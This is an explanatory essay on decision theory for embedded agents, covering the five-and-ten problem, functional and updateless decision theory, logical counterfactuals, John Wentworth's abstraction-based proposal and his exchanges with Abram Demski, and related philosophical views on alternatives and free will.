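# John Wentworth's proposal to ground counterfactuals in abstract models of the world

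## Why an agent inside its world struggles to ask what would happen if it acted otherwise

A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if something were other than it is. Choosing depends on such claims. A driver who turns left, for example, usually has some idea of where the right turn would have led. Most formal theories of rational choice place the chooser outside the situation that the choice affects. But a chooser that is physically part of the world it reasons about may be able to work out what it is going to do, and it would then know that every alternative is false. John Wentworth argued in 2019 that this problem and several related ones mostly reduce to understanding abstraction, meaning models that discard detail and still predict. Researchers had already tried several ways around the problem.

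### Agents outside and inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, so he can choose by running through the possible inputs and picking the one with the best result. His brain is not part of the game, so he never has to think about it. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is a physical part of the world she models and acts on. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She is also made of the same stuff as everything else in it, and which action she takes is a fact about the world that can be deduced like any other.

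Why should she care about actions she will not take? The standard theory of choice tells an agent to pick the action with the highest expected utility, an average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by how probable they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the case of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She needs the probability of passing if she studies and the probability of passing if she does not, and she will only do one of the two. For an action A and the possible states S of the world, the formula is

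EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(S and A).

The difficulty is in defining "if". Probability theory offers one definition, the conditional probability P(S | A), which is P(S and A) divided by P(A). When an agent is certain it will not do A, P(A) = 0 and the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Causal models offer another reading. A causal model is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected, the flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the gas connected, the igniter pressed, the meat on and the knob at 3, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. To work out what would have happened if the flame had been low, we replace the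 rule for the flame with "flame = 1" and recompute. The meat is now rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because it is a cause of the flame, not an effect. An intervention like this sets a variable by hand, cuts it off from its usual causes and recomputes whatever depends on it.

An agent with this kind of model, which contains a variable for its own action, could evaluate actions it will never take. Emmy isn't given such a model. She has a description of the world in which her own machinery is one part among others, and she has to find in it a variable that represents her own action and a way to disconnect that variable from its causes.

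### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant show what can happen when an agent relies on logic alone. The agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. The world is a short program that pays out whatever the agent picks. The agent is also a program, and it has the source code of both. It searches at length for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take 5 I get x, and if I take 10 I get y". If it finds one with x larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. One would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

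Given enough time to search, the agent takes the $5. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", and suppose S has a proof. The agent finds the proof, compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5. S is then true. Its first half is true because the agent took the $5 and got $5. Its second half is true because the agent did not take the $10, and in ordinary logic an "if … then" sentence with a false first part is true whatever comes after. So if S has a proof, S is true, and the agent can prove this from its own axioms.

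Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that applies here. If a system can prove that P is true if P is provable, then it can prove P. In symbols, this is □(□P → P) → □P, where □P means "P is provable". So S has a proof, and we no longer need to suppose that it does. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The problem comes from using logic's "if" to compare actions. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. S is true only because the agent rejects the ten, which it does because of S. The agent has made no logical mistake, and thinking for longer does not help. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof.

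One possible fix is for the agent to act on the shortest proof it finds, which gives the right answer in this example. But if someone rewrites the world program to do the same thing in a more convoluted way, the legitimate proof gets longer while the spurious one barely does. Another fix is to give every action some small probability, since no agent can be completely sure of its own hardware. This avoids dividing by zero, but it doesn't make the answers sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it would then be insane, so it always goes left.

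Forcing the agent to occasionally try each action at random works better, because the agent learns from what happens, but it learns only the consequences of acting unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. The agent may go unpunished if it steals in a rare random experiment, but it would not be hired if it were generally disposed to steal. Other writers propose making the agent forget facts about itself until what it still knows is consistent with either choice.

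The right answer to a decision problem is obvious from outside. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this is because whoever writes down the problem has already divided the world into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole in it, "which is most of the work". An embedded agent has to make that division from within. A related problem arises in the free will debate, where, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains, people disagree over what "she could have voted otherwise" means if physical law had already settled her vote. Resolving that disagreement would not be enough to design an agent, which also needs a procedure that returns a usable value for each option.

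### A dilemma against a copy

The five-and-ten problem requires removing one agent-shaped piece from the world, and the next case requires removing two. An agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The two are in separate rooms and do not communicate. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
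| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In causal decision theory, the "if" in expected utility means an intervention on the agent's own act. Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates. No causal path runs between the rooms, so intervening on the agent's act doesn't change p. Cooperating is then worth 3p, and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is higher by 1 + p for any p. The agent therefore defects, the copy defects by the same reasoning, and each gets 1.

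Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, discuss the same dilemma with dollar amounts of their own and reject this advice. Their functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Agent and copy run the same one. If it returns "cooperate", both cooperate and the agent gets 3; if it returns "defect", both defect and the agent gets 1. The outcomes worth 5 and 0 never enter the comparison, and the agent cooperates. Written as rules, with V for the value of the outcome and E for its expected value, the theories differ in which variable they set:

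- Causal decision theory: choose the action a that maximizes E(V | do(Act = a)), given what one has observed.
- FDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)), where P is the agent's probabilities, G a graph of what depends on what, and x its observations.

Causal decision theorists know that cooperating copies end up richer. They usually reply that some situations reward irrational people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports for a closely related puzzle called Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theory, which uses plain conditional probability, also cooperates, because cooperating is good evidence that the copy does the same. However, it has the same problem with zero probabilities. As Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it, the theory leaves out any action the agent gives probability zero, so an agent certain that it will defect never considers cooperating.

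Wei Dai (2009) proposed a related theory earlier, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asked the reader to imagine being a program that receives an input and must return an output. The world is a larger program that calls this one, perhaps in several places. The agent should return the output with the best logical consequences for how the larger program runs, without first discarding the possibilities that its input rules out. The post did not yet use the name updateless decision theory (UDT) (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of decision theory*). In the version McAllister (2011) gave in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything: it scores every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, then looks up what the best one prescribes for the input it received.

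A card game in Demski and Garrabrant's survey shows why anyone would want this. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob can tell that a hidden card is high, so she loses a full dollar on every high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob stays at one half and she always loses 25 cents. An agent following UDT therefore keeps the card hidden even when it is low.

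### Supposing that a computation came out differently

FDT corrects the advice in the copy dilemma, but it requires the agent to reason about impossible events. The output of a fixed procedure on a fixed input is a mathematical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. An agent that will in fact cooperate has to ask what would follow if the procedure returned "defect", which happens in no possible world. A claim about what would follow if a fixed computation gave a different output is a logical counterfactual. The classic accounts of counterfactuals offer little help with these. On Robert Stalnaker's 1968 analysis, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the nearest world where its antecedent holds, and it is automatically true if there is no such world. "If the procedure returned 'defect', I would get 0" is then vacuously true, and so is the same sentence with 5 or a million, as in the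 five-and-ten problem.

An ideal statement of FDT would use an operator that takes any logical sentence and returns the agent's beliefs on the supposition that it is true, but Yudkowsky and Soares write that it is not clear how to define one. They instead assume that the agent is given the graph G. Judea Pearl and others have worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but no such method existed for graphs that also cover logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Wei Dai's post leaves the same gap by assuming a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies beliefs about what each output would lead to, without explaining how.

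Yudkowsky and Soares defend reasoning from impossible suppositions by pointing out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is imperfect because those mathematicians do not know which of the two is the contradiction, whereas an agent that has proved what it will do knows which of its options is impossible.

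### Shorter proofs as a guide

Scott Garrabrant tried to fill the gap with an informal conjecture about proof length, which he put forward at a MIRI workshop. Logic can derive anything from a false premise, but some derivations are direct, while others are longer because they go through the contradiction. Garrabrant conjectured that when "if φ then ψ" has a much shorter proof than "if φ then not ψ", ψ is a genuine counterfactual consequence of φ.

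*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes it with another pair of small programs, a world and an agent. They involve Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. In this world, action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, action 1 would intuitively yield 10. Yet PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0.

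The argument resembles the one about the five and the ten. It works within PA and begins by supposing that the agent takes action 1 and gets a payoff other than 0. That payoff implies that PA is consistent. The action implies that the agent's search succeeded, so PA proves that action 1 yields 10. PA can also retrace the search and prove that the agent takes action 1. PA therefore proves that the payoff is 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The supposition is therefore false, and if the agent takes action 1, the payoff must be 0. PA has no proof of the opposite conclusion, so the standard of proof length favors the wrong answer. Limiting how long the agent may search does not save the conjecture, because the proof of the wrong answer stays short and any proof of the right one must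 be longer than the limit.

The post also explains that the mistake is to reason backward from the action to its cause, the successful search, and draw a conclusion from there. An intervention in a causal model forbids this step because it first cuts the variable off from its causes. Logic had no good counterpart to that cut. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* added the consistency of PA to the premises and then compared proof lengths in an attempt to save the idea, but according to an update at the top of the post, this version also fails. *Counterfactual Induction* later built proof length into a formal system that gives definite answers about impossible worlds, but this required generalizing the notion of probability.

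Another proposal, *Operationalizing FDT*, aims to define the missing logical operator directly. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* concludes that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional probabilities after all, but acknowledges that it has no concrete construction that avoids the foolish choices this can lead to. Logicians are still working on conditionals with impossible antecedents, for example in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

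*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) is the recent work closest to the embedded agent's problem. It defines what an agent should expect from an action to which it gives probability zero. The agent infers that it must be in a different universe than it had thought, and it falls back on its prior beliefs about which universes are possible. This gives it a definite answer about what would happen if it acted otherwise, but the answer depends on that prior. Under this definition, mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can be an equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response to the other's.

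## Wentworth's case for understanding abstraction before decision theory

Most of these proposals give the agent a complete description of its world, or a graph of it, and look for a rule that turns the description into counterfactuals. Wentworth starts from the fact that an embedded agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so it will rarely have such a description. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019) he goes through the problems in Demski and Garrabrant's survey one group at a time and argues that the hard part of each is a question about abstraction. He presents this as an intuition he wants to explain, and offers no proof.

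### What a small map can answer

Wentworth calls the agent's model the map and the world it describes the territory. A map that sits inside its territory has to leave things out, unless the territory is so regular that a short description captures all of it. The map must still predict something to be useful, so it has to be an abstraction that is reliable for some questions and not for others. For example, the average energy of a gas and the number of its particles are enough to predict its pressure, without tracking any single particle. An engineer who treats a patch of circuitry as a logic gate counts both 0.01 and 0.02 volts as zero and can still predict the outputs, apart from rare errors due to noise. A street map of New York omits the potholes and water mains but answers most questions about distance.

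Most of the theory Wentworth asks for concerns queries, the questions put to a model. He wants to know which queries one can answer with a given map, how to translate "how far is Times Square from the Met?" into a question about two symbols and a scale, what the smallest map is for answering a given class of queries, and how a construction crew can use a street map and a water-main map together. Statistical mechanics was the only field he knew of that quantified approximate abstractions. A commenter pointed out that his list had missed the computation needed to find an abstraction. In games with hidden information, finding a near-optimal abstraction of the game typically takes at least as much computation as finding a near-optimal solution to the game. An embedded agent therefore needs maps that it can compute with its limited resources and that are small enough to store.

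Another problem with a map inside its territory is that other things in the territory can read it. A malicious official could look up Google's traffic predictions for New York and close whichever roads they showed as clear. Drivers also make the predictions wrong, without malice, when they all follow the recommended route and fill it with traffic. Wentworth suggests that the map's makers could randomize over several routes and settle into an equilibrium, but this treats the map as a player in a game without saying what its payoff is. He expects a theory of ordinary maps, which do not describe themselves, to supply the answer, and this is one of his main reasons for studying abstraction before self-reference.

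### Three conditions for choosing on a map

An agent may want to know what would happen if it dropped an apple on a table, even though it can see from its own program that it won't. If it maximizes an expected utility E[u(x)], then x has to stand for a scenario in which it drops the apple, and the expectation E comes from its map. The agent is putting counterfactual queries to the map, so Wentworth concludes that the map must be a causal model. He lists what a theory of abstraction has to provide before an agent can plan on its map and expect the plan to work:

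- The map and the territory are both causal.
- Counterfactuals on the map correspond to counterfactuals on the territory.
- The agent can tell which counterfactuals on the map concern its own computations and actions, which means it has to recognize itself there.

In the gas grill example, the map's counterfactual corresponds to the territory's if turning down the real flame makes the real meat rare, as the model predicts.

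An agent with such a map would do well in the five-and-ten problem. It could set its own action to "take the ten" and compute a payoff of $10, even after proving that it would take the five. But Wentworth does not show how to meet the three conditions. He gives no procedure for turning the source code of the agent and the world into a causal map with the agent's action marked on it. Recognizing oneself on the map is also largely the same problem as dividing the world into an agent and everything else, which Demski and Garrabrant had identified as most of the difficulty.

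In Wentworth's account, an agent has to use abstractions because its map is small, and counterfactuals come from the map's causal form. He does not argue in this post that alternatives exist because the map leaves details out.

One commenter asked whether a video camera makes maps, since a recording is not a causal diagram. Wentworth replied that maps need not be causal in general, and that a camera's bits could be a map of whatever it films. Agents need causal maps because they optimize and because they reflect on how they make their maps. Another commenter doubted that there was any fact about which part of the world was "me optimising". To this commenter, a bedroom arranged to encourage reading seemed a better candidate than a startle at a loud noise. Wentworth agreed that the boundary is loose for inputs, since the agent could start at the eye or at the optic nerve. For outputs, he proposed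 a sharper test, in which the agent includes whatever it assumes it controls when it plans. A driver can therefore count her car as part of herself. This test is more useful to an observer trying to identify an agent than to an agent trying to identify itself, because it presupposes a planner that already knows what it controls.

Wentworth deliberately leaves open what the agent should do about its copies. His conditions require that it be able to recognize them on the map, but in the copy dilemma it could then intervene on its own act alone, as causal decision theory recommends, or on the output of the shared procedure, as FDT recommends. He writes that some ways of handling copies may yield more utility than others, but that even discussing them requires abstraction on causal models. A theory of abstraction doesn't depend on how the agent handles copies, so researchers can add a way of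 handling them later.

He also postpones the problems of self-improving agents. Such an agent has to work out what would happen if it changed the process that makes its maps, and whether goals stated on the old map still make sense on the new one. Wentworth wants a theory that can handle a map containing a copy of itself before anyone attempts these problems. The theory also can't treat an agent made of parts as a black box, because some of the parts may have goals of their own. It has to describe what goes on inside the agent as causal processes that a computer could run.

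### Demski's objections

Abram Demski, one of the survey's two authors, replied in the comments. He thought a researcher might find the right theory by studying only maps that do not describe themselves, but that this setting allows many tempting simplifications that the constraints of self-reference would help rule out. He doubted, for instance, that the standard for a good map would carry over unchanged. Once a map's predictions affect the territory, a prediction of disaster can cause the disaster, and the map would still rate as a success if it were judged only on accuracy.

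Demski's larger concern was that self-reference may change what kind of thing a belief is. If a map does not describe itself, we can reasonably treat its statements as basically true or false, with some allowance for vagueness. The paradoxes of self-reference may require a different logic, and probability may have to change too. One approach uses reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and that randomize when a definite answer would make itself wrong. Demski suspected that this randomness might be fundamentally different from uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know whether it rained last night is uncertain about a settled fact, whereas a traffic map has to treat congestion as random because the congestion depends on the map's prediction. He added that the same argument might apply to abstraction.

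Wentworth agreed that this was the right problem but was more confident that beliefs would still look like probabilities. He thought a single interpretation might cover both kinds of randomness, and that throwing away information was the key to finding it. His example was a puzzle in which someone rolls two dice, sees the result, and wants to forget everything about the sum while remembering as much else as possible.

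Another commenter worked out a method, which Wentworth confirmed with a small correction. If the dice show 3 and 5, which add up to 8, the method lists that pair along with one randomly chosen pair for each other possible sum. Each pair gets the probability that its sum had before the roll, so the pair adding to 2 gets 1/36, the pair adding to 3 gets 2/36 and the real pair gets 5/36. The list gives no information about the sum, but it rules out 25 of the 36 possible rolls. The method needed randomized beliefs even though nothing in the puzzle refers to itself. This supports Wentworth's hunch that forgetting and randomness are connected, but it does not show that the traffic map's randomness is of the same kind.

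The two also disagreed about time. Wentworth pictured an embedded agent as a finite piece of a giant circuit that takes in information, computes for a while and makes one choice. Demski suggested imagining a flow through a fluid instead. He argued that an agent with limited computing power cannot expect to get any particular decision right, so a theory of rationality should describe how the agent improves. It should also address how the agent came to face the decision, and Demski thought it unlikely that agents ever arise without a learning process. He modeled this approach on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Its assignments can violate the laws of probability at any given moment, but they come closer to satisfying those laws over time. He thought UDT ultimately fails largely because it is static.

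Wentworth accepted that a full theory would have to cover learning, but he did not expect anyone to make significant progress on it without first understanding the single decision. He gave the example of cats: people recognized that cats pursue goals, and worked out some of what they want and can learn, long before anyone knew that evolution had produced them. With a theory of what a cat is doing now, researchers would also know what a theory of learning processes has to explain.

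Demski replied that this overstated the case. Wentworth's own analysis had compared a single-celled organism's decision-making to gradient descent, a learning method that makes many small corrections, rather than to expected utility maximization. He added that single decisions had received much more attention, so the easier discoveries were probably elsewhere. Still, Demski did not think Wentworth's direction was a mistake and encouraged him to continue if he was making progress. Demski admitted that theories of learning tend to describe the long run and avoid finite problems.

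That admission matters for counterfactuals because the agent in the five-and-ten problem chooses only once and has no long run. The cat example supports less than Wentworth needs, because we can recognize that a cat has goals without working out what it should expect from an action it will never take.

### When an abstraction is valid

Wentworth later wrote *Abstraction 2020*, a series of posts aimed at a theory of abstraction that would suit embedded agents. He was still pursuing the idea two years later. *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an AXRP interview, described his plan as understanding agency through natural abstractions, roughly those that many different learners would arrive at independently.

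One post in the series, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, gives a test for which details a model can safely drop. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat other stars as points, because the way mass is spread within a distant star makes almost no difference from here. Someone who types "4+3" into a computer can ignore the exact voltages in the processor, which have no effect more than a few microns away except through the numbers they encode. In both cases the model keeps what is relevant far away and discards the rest. Let X be the detailed state of one part of the world, f(X) a summary of it and Y anything far away. The summary is good enough for prediction if

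P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

Planning needs a version with interventions. For any two detailed states x and x′ that have the same summary,

P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y | do(X = x′)).

Wentworth's example is a road trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. If the second half of the trip depends only on reaching the highway by noon, all routes through the Bay Area that do so are equivalent. The equivalence must also hold under further interventions, since the traveler will want to compare routes within Los Angeles. A commenter asked about leaks in abstractions, such as row hammer, an attack in which repeatedly accessing some memory cells disturbs the charge in their neighbors, so that details a programmer had every reason to ignore affect the result.

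*Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* (2020), in which Wentworth returned to the question of copies, restates the test for a world with several parts. An abstraction is valid when the low-level parts are independent given the high-level variables. For two parts with details L₁ and L₂ and summaries H₁ and H₂,

P(L₁, L₂ | H₁, H₂) = P(L₁ | H₁, H₂) × P(L₂ | H₁, H₂).

The plasma in two distant stars passes this test, at least approximately. Once an astronomer knows each star's mass, momentum and center of mass, observing the plasma in one reveals nothing more about the plasma in the other. Wentworth explained in the comments that two stars could have matching flares by chance without invalidating the abstraction, just as two dice sometimes show the same number. The abstraction would fail if the flares were systematically correlated, because the summaries would then omit information that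 one star's plasma gives about the other's. Whether an abstraction is valid also depends on the class of queries it is used to answer. Treating stars as points works for queries about their motion when they are far apart, but fails when they come close enough to tear each other apart.

### Two copies described as one agent

Calling a running program an agent also uses an abstraction. It discards the program's loops, function calls and arithmetic, and keeps only the statement that the output maximizes some objective, given the input. Wentworth asks when this description is valid and applies the question to two instances of one program whose choices jointly determine the outcome.

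Suppose first that the model describes only one of the instances as a maximizer. This fails the test because the model discards the structure of that instance's calculation, which the other instance shares. For example, imagine that two differently written programs, A and B, both fit the high-level description and are equally likely. If the details were independent, the chance that both instances run A would be one in four. Because the instances are copies, it is one in two. Looking inside one instance reveals which program the other runs, and the high-level description does not account for this connection. Wentworth compares the instances to two organisms of the same species, where the genome of one contains information about the genome of the other.

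If the model instead has one boundary around both instances and their shared source code, the correlated details are all on the same side of it. Describing the whole as a single maximizer can then be valid, but only if the system really does maximize something. Drawing a boundary around every running instance of an arbitrary script does not make it an agent. The model now contains one choice instead of two, so in the copy dilemma either both instances cooperate or both defect. FDT reaches the same result through a rule about how an agent should choose, while Wentworth starts by asking when a description is accurate.

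He saw this as the main attraction of the approach. Whether cooperating with a copy is optimal depends on which outcomes one counts as available, and decision theorists disagree about that. Wentworth would fix a notion of optimality first, then ask in which situations a system fits it. The question "Is my decision process optimal right now?" becomes "Is this agent abstraction valid right now?" The approach would also explain why an agent might sometimes randomize. Random choices could make one instance's details independent of the other's, so that separate descriptions become valid.

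Wentworth acknowledged "huge glaring holes" in the argument, mainly that he could not say why the agent should care whether the abstraction is valid. Describing one copy alone gives wrong answers to queries about how the inner workings of the two are correlated, but the payoffs depend only on what each copy outputs for a given input. If A and B always return the same output, it makes no difference to the agent which of them is running. Wentworth himself requires an abstraction to be reliable only for some class of queries, and he had not shown that the agent needs to ask any of the queries for which this one fails.

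Wentworth suggested an answer: if the agent treats its own input-output behavior as unknown, then learning that both copies run the same code tells it that their outputs will match. He called this reply hand-wavy. He suspected that one could redefine an intervention as replacing information about the agent's behavior with other information, but he had not worked this out. Until someone does, the argument gives a reason to describe the copies together but doesn't show that the agent should choose for both.

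The other gap concerns agents that compute the same function without a common origin, much as two species can evolve the same trait separately. Their low-level structures would not be correlated, so the independence test gives no reason to put them inside one boundary. FDT may still treat them as one because they compute the same function. Wentworth deferred on this point to Demski, who had argued that a decision theory for embedded agents should address behavior that is correlated for a reason, and not necessarily programs that happen to be identical.

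## The view that alternatives exist because a model leaves details out

Wentworth derives an agent's counterfactuals from the causal structure of its map, while other writers attribute them to the details the map leaves out. A complete description of a deterministic world, including the agent, is consistent with only one action. Without the details of the agent's inner workings, the description may be consistent with several actions, and the agent can compare them because none involves a contradiction. On this view, an embedded agent's map is too small to hold every detail, which forces the agent to use abstractions and also gives it alternatives to choose between.

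*Logical Counterfactuals are Low Res* (2018), a post by Shminux on the forum LessWrong, compares this to looking at a road from high up. The road looks like a single lane, so a car that turned right looks as though it could have turned left. Closer up, we can see that the car was in a lane that only goes right. The worlds in which it turns left differ from ours in some feature we couldn't see from above. Shminux therefore replaces the question "What would follow if the same algorithm gave a different output?" with an ordinary question, "Which small difference in the algorithm or its inputs would have produced that output?"

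One version of the view holds that a logical counterfactual is valid for an agent if and only if it is consistent with what the agent knows. Someone who has never tried to factor 3871 can suppose that it is prime and work out what follows. Once she finds that it equals 49 × 79, the supposition is no longer valid for her. Similarly, an agent can consider each possible output of its decision procedure until the procedure finishes. The weakness of this criterion is that the agent has options only while it doesn't know what it will do. An agent with its own source code and plenty of time, like the one in the five-and-ten problem, may prove what it will do before comparing its options, and the criterion then leaves it with only one.

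### Forgetting on purpose

Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) proposes that such an agent use erasure, which means deliberately forgetting facts about an agent so that more than one choice is consistent with what remains. Leong cites Shminux's argument as similar to his own, but he would forget specific information that does not affect the outcome rather than blur the whole model.

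In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that remembers it is a utility maximizer can only take the ten, so it has nothing to decide. Leong has it forget this too. All it still knows about itself is that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 with probability 1 − p. Its expected payoff is

5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p,

which is highest at p = 0, so the agent takes the $10. The spurious proof relies on the agent's source code, which the agent has set aside, and it doesn't need to try actions at random either.

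This is also a difference between erasure and Wentworth's agent abstraction, which keeps the statement that the output maximizes some objective. That statement determines the action unless two options tie. A model can therefore leave out almost everything about an agent and still allow it only one action.

Leong's harder case is a version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent box. A perfect predictor puts $1 million in the box if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the money, will take only that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. An agent that sees the million can infer that it will take one box. To restore a choice, Leong erases the agent's decision and the fact that the box is full, because that fact reveals the decision. Two kinds of agent are then possible. Taking one box is better, because agents that do so see the million and receive it, while agents that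 take both find the transparent box empty and leave with $1,000.

However, this answers a different question. The agent had to decide what to do in front of a full box, but Leong compares agents regardless of what they see. He accepts this as a slight change to the problem. He also points out that the predictor has to predict what a two-boxer would do on seeing the million, which no two-boxer can ever see. His solution is to have the predictor simulate the agent's response to an input that represents a full box. This is well defined, since a program can have an output for an input it will never receive, but the situation represented is still impossible for that agent. Leong returned to the case in November 2019 in a post titled *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*.

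Forgetting too much causes another problem. Suppose agents who take one box are later offered a choice of $1,000 or $2,000, and those who take both are offered $0 or $10 million. An agent that has forgotten it is a maximizer can't predict its later choice, so it can't work out what taking one box is worth. Leong proposes choosing a single policy for all three decisions. The best policy that starts with one box earns $1,002,000, and the best that starts with both earns $10,001,000. Erasure then works again, but only after someone has reformulated the problem so that the forgotten fact no longer matters. Erasure also starts from a causal model in which someone has already identified the agent, which is much of what Wentworth wants a theory of abstraction to provide.

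Wentworth and a commenter on *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* disagreed about what kind of ignorance an abstraction involves. The commenter thought Wentworth could not avoid logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts one could work out from what one already knows. Wentworth replied that abstraction usually resembles statistical mechanics, where the available data summarize a system but don't determine most of its details. For example, if someone tells us there is a tree over there, we still don't know its species, its size or where its branches point.

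The commenter then distinguished people who never had the details from people who had them and threw them away, for instance by modeling a human as an agent despite knowing low-level facts that contradict the model. Both groups end up with the same model and plan equally well with it, but the commenter thought the second group's ignorance could be called logical uncertainty. Wentworth replied that there was no contradictory information to throw away, because the low-level facts conflict only with answers the abstract model was never meant to give. The commenter's description fits erasure better, because an agent that knows its source code and has worked out what it will do has to set that knowledge aside. Wentworth's reply covers such an agent only if its abstract model is valid for the query "what would I get if I took the other bill?"

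### Options at the level of agents

The philosopher Christian List gives the most careful version of the argument from missing detail in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2014). He calls a world deterministic if any two possible histories that match up to some time t also match forever after. In symbols, hₜ = h′ₜ implies h = h′, where hₜ is the history h up to time t. A function σ maps each physical state to the psychological state it produces, and many physical states can produce the same psychological state.

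Suppose the laws of physics always take state s₁ to s₃ and state s₂ to s₄. A psychologist cannot tell s₁ from s₂, since in both a customer is deciding what to drink. In s₃ she orders tea, and in s₄ she orders coffee. The psychological state σ(s₁) = σ(s₂) therefore has two possible successors, so the world is indeterministic in psychological terms even though it is deterministic in physical terms.

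By itself this might show only that psychologists make imperfect predictions. List argues that the psychological description is the right one for questions about what someone can do. When we say that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, we mean that he could have given his capacities as an agent, not given the earlier position of every particle. List also holds that the best science of any domain is our best guide to what exists in it. Decision theory and game theory describe people as choosing from sets of options, and adding an option that nobody takes can change what these theories predict. He concludes that the options are real.

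List says that discovering that human psychology is itself deterministic would undermine his view. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because theories of human choice allow people to act against their preferences. But if an embedded agent knows that it strictly maximizes a known objective, the theory that describes it as an agent already determines what it does, so by List's test it cannot do otherwise.

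Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, object that List's argument fails even for humans. List accepts that the physical facts fix the psychological ones. If we hold fixed the physical past and the laws of nature, only one physical future is possible, and so only one psychological future. The customer has two possible futures only if we hold fixed less than that, and Cyr and Gilley argue that List gives no reason to do so. They imagine a video game in which the current screen seems to allow two continuations. Different strings of code could have produced that screen, but each string leads to only one continuation. A player who discovered this would be right to conclude that she had no genuine alternative. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, argues for a similar conclusion using a probabilistic model built on assumptions he thinks List is committed to.

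To the objection that such possibilities only reflect our ignorance, List (2022) replies in *Special-science counterfactuals*. He argues that it would be unsystematic to treat indeterminism as real in physics but as ignorance in every other science. An agent can decide what to do without settling this dispute, by comparing options that are possible only as far as it knows. But it still has to decide which facts to hold fixed, because the value of each option depends on them.

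The argument also yields alternatives where nobody is choosing, as in the weather and genetic mutations, which are among List's examples of higher-level indeterminism. In a footnote to the earlier paper, List considers adding the requirement that the agent would succeed if it tried. This would exclude outcomes the agent does not control, but he leaves it out for simplicity. The requirement is itself a counterfactual, and the missing details were supposed to provide an embedded agent with counterfactuals.

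A commenter on Wentworth's 2020 post, apparently Jessica Taylor, located choice in the first-person point of view instead. Expected utility theory assumes that "you" are choosing between options, and the five-and-ten problem describes "you" in front of two bills. The free will puzzle arises when we ask whether a physical world described from outside contains any such choice. The commenter thought it might be impossible to show that it does unless physics is partly first-personal, because causes are things one can intervene on and interventions come from someone's actions. Wentworth admired the idea but said he had been trying to remove the first person, by looking for a third-person interpretation of probability and by grounding utility maximization in selection processes. If the commenter is right, leaving details out of an outside description makes an observer uncertain about an agent,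 but it doesn't explain why the possibilities are options for the agent.

### What the missing details do not settle

Suppose that we grant the agent its options. It still has to work out what each one is worth. Here is an invented example, which none of these writers uses. An agent is in one of eight equally likely inner states. Four of them lead it to choose act A, and four lead it to choose act B. A hidden factor, which the act does not affect, pays 10 in some of the states and 0 in the others:

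| | Factor pays 10 | Factor pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **States leading to A** | 3 | 1 |
| **States leading to B** | 1 | 3 |

The agent's model leaves out which state it is in, so both acts are open to it. If it conditions on each act, it gets

E(V | A) = 10 × 3/4 = 7.5 and E(V | B) = 10 × 1/4 = 2.5.

If it intervenes on its act, the hidden factor stays as it was. The factor pays in four of the eight states, so

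E(V | do(A)) = E(V | do(B)) = 10 × 4/8 = 5.

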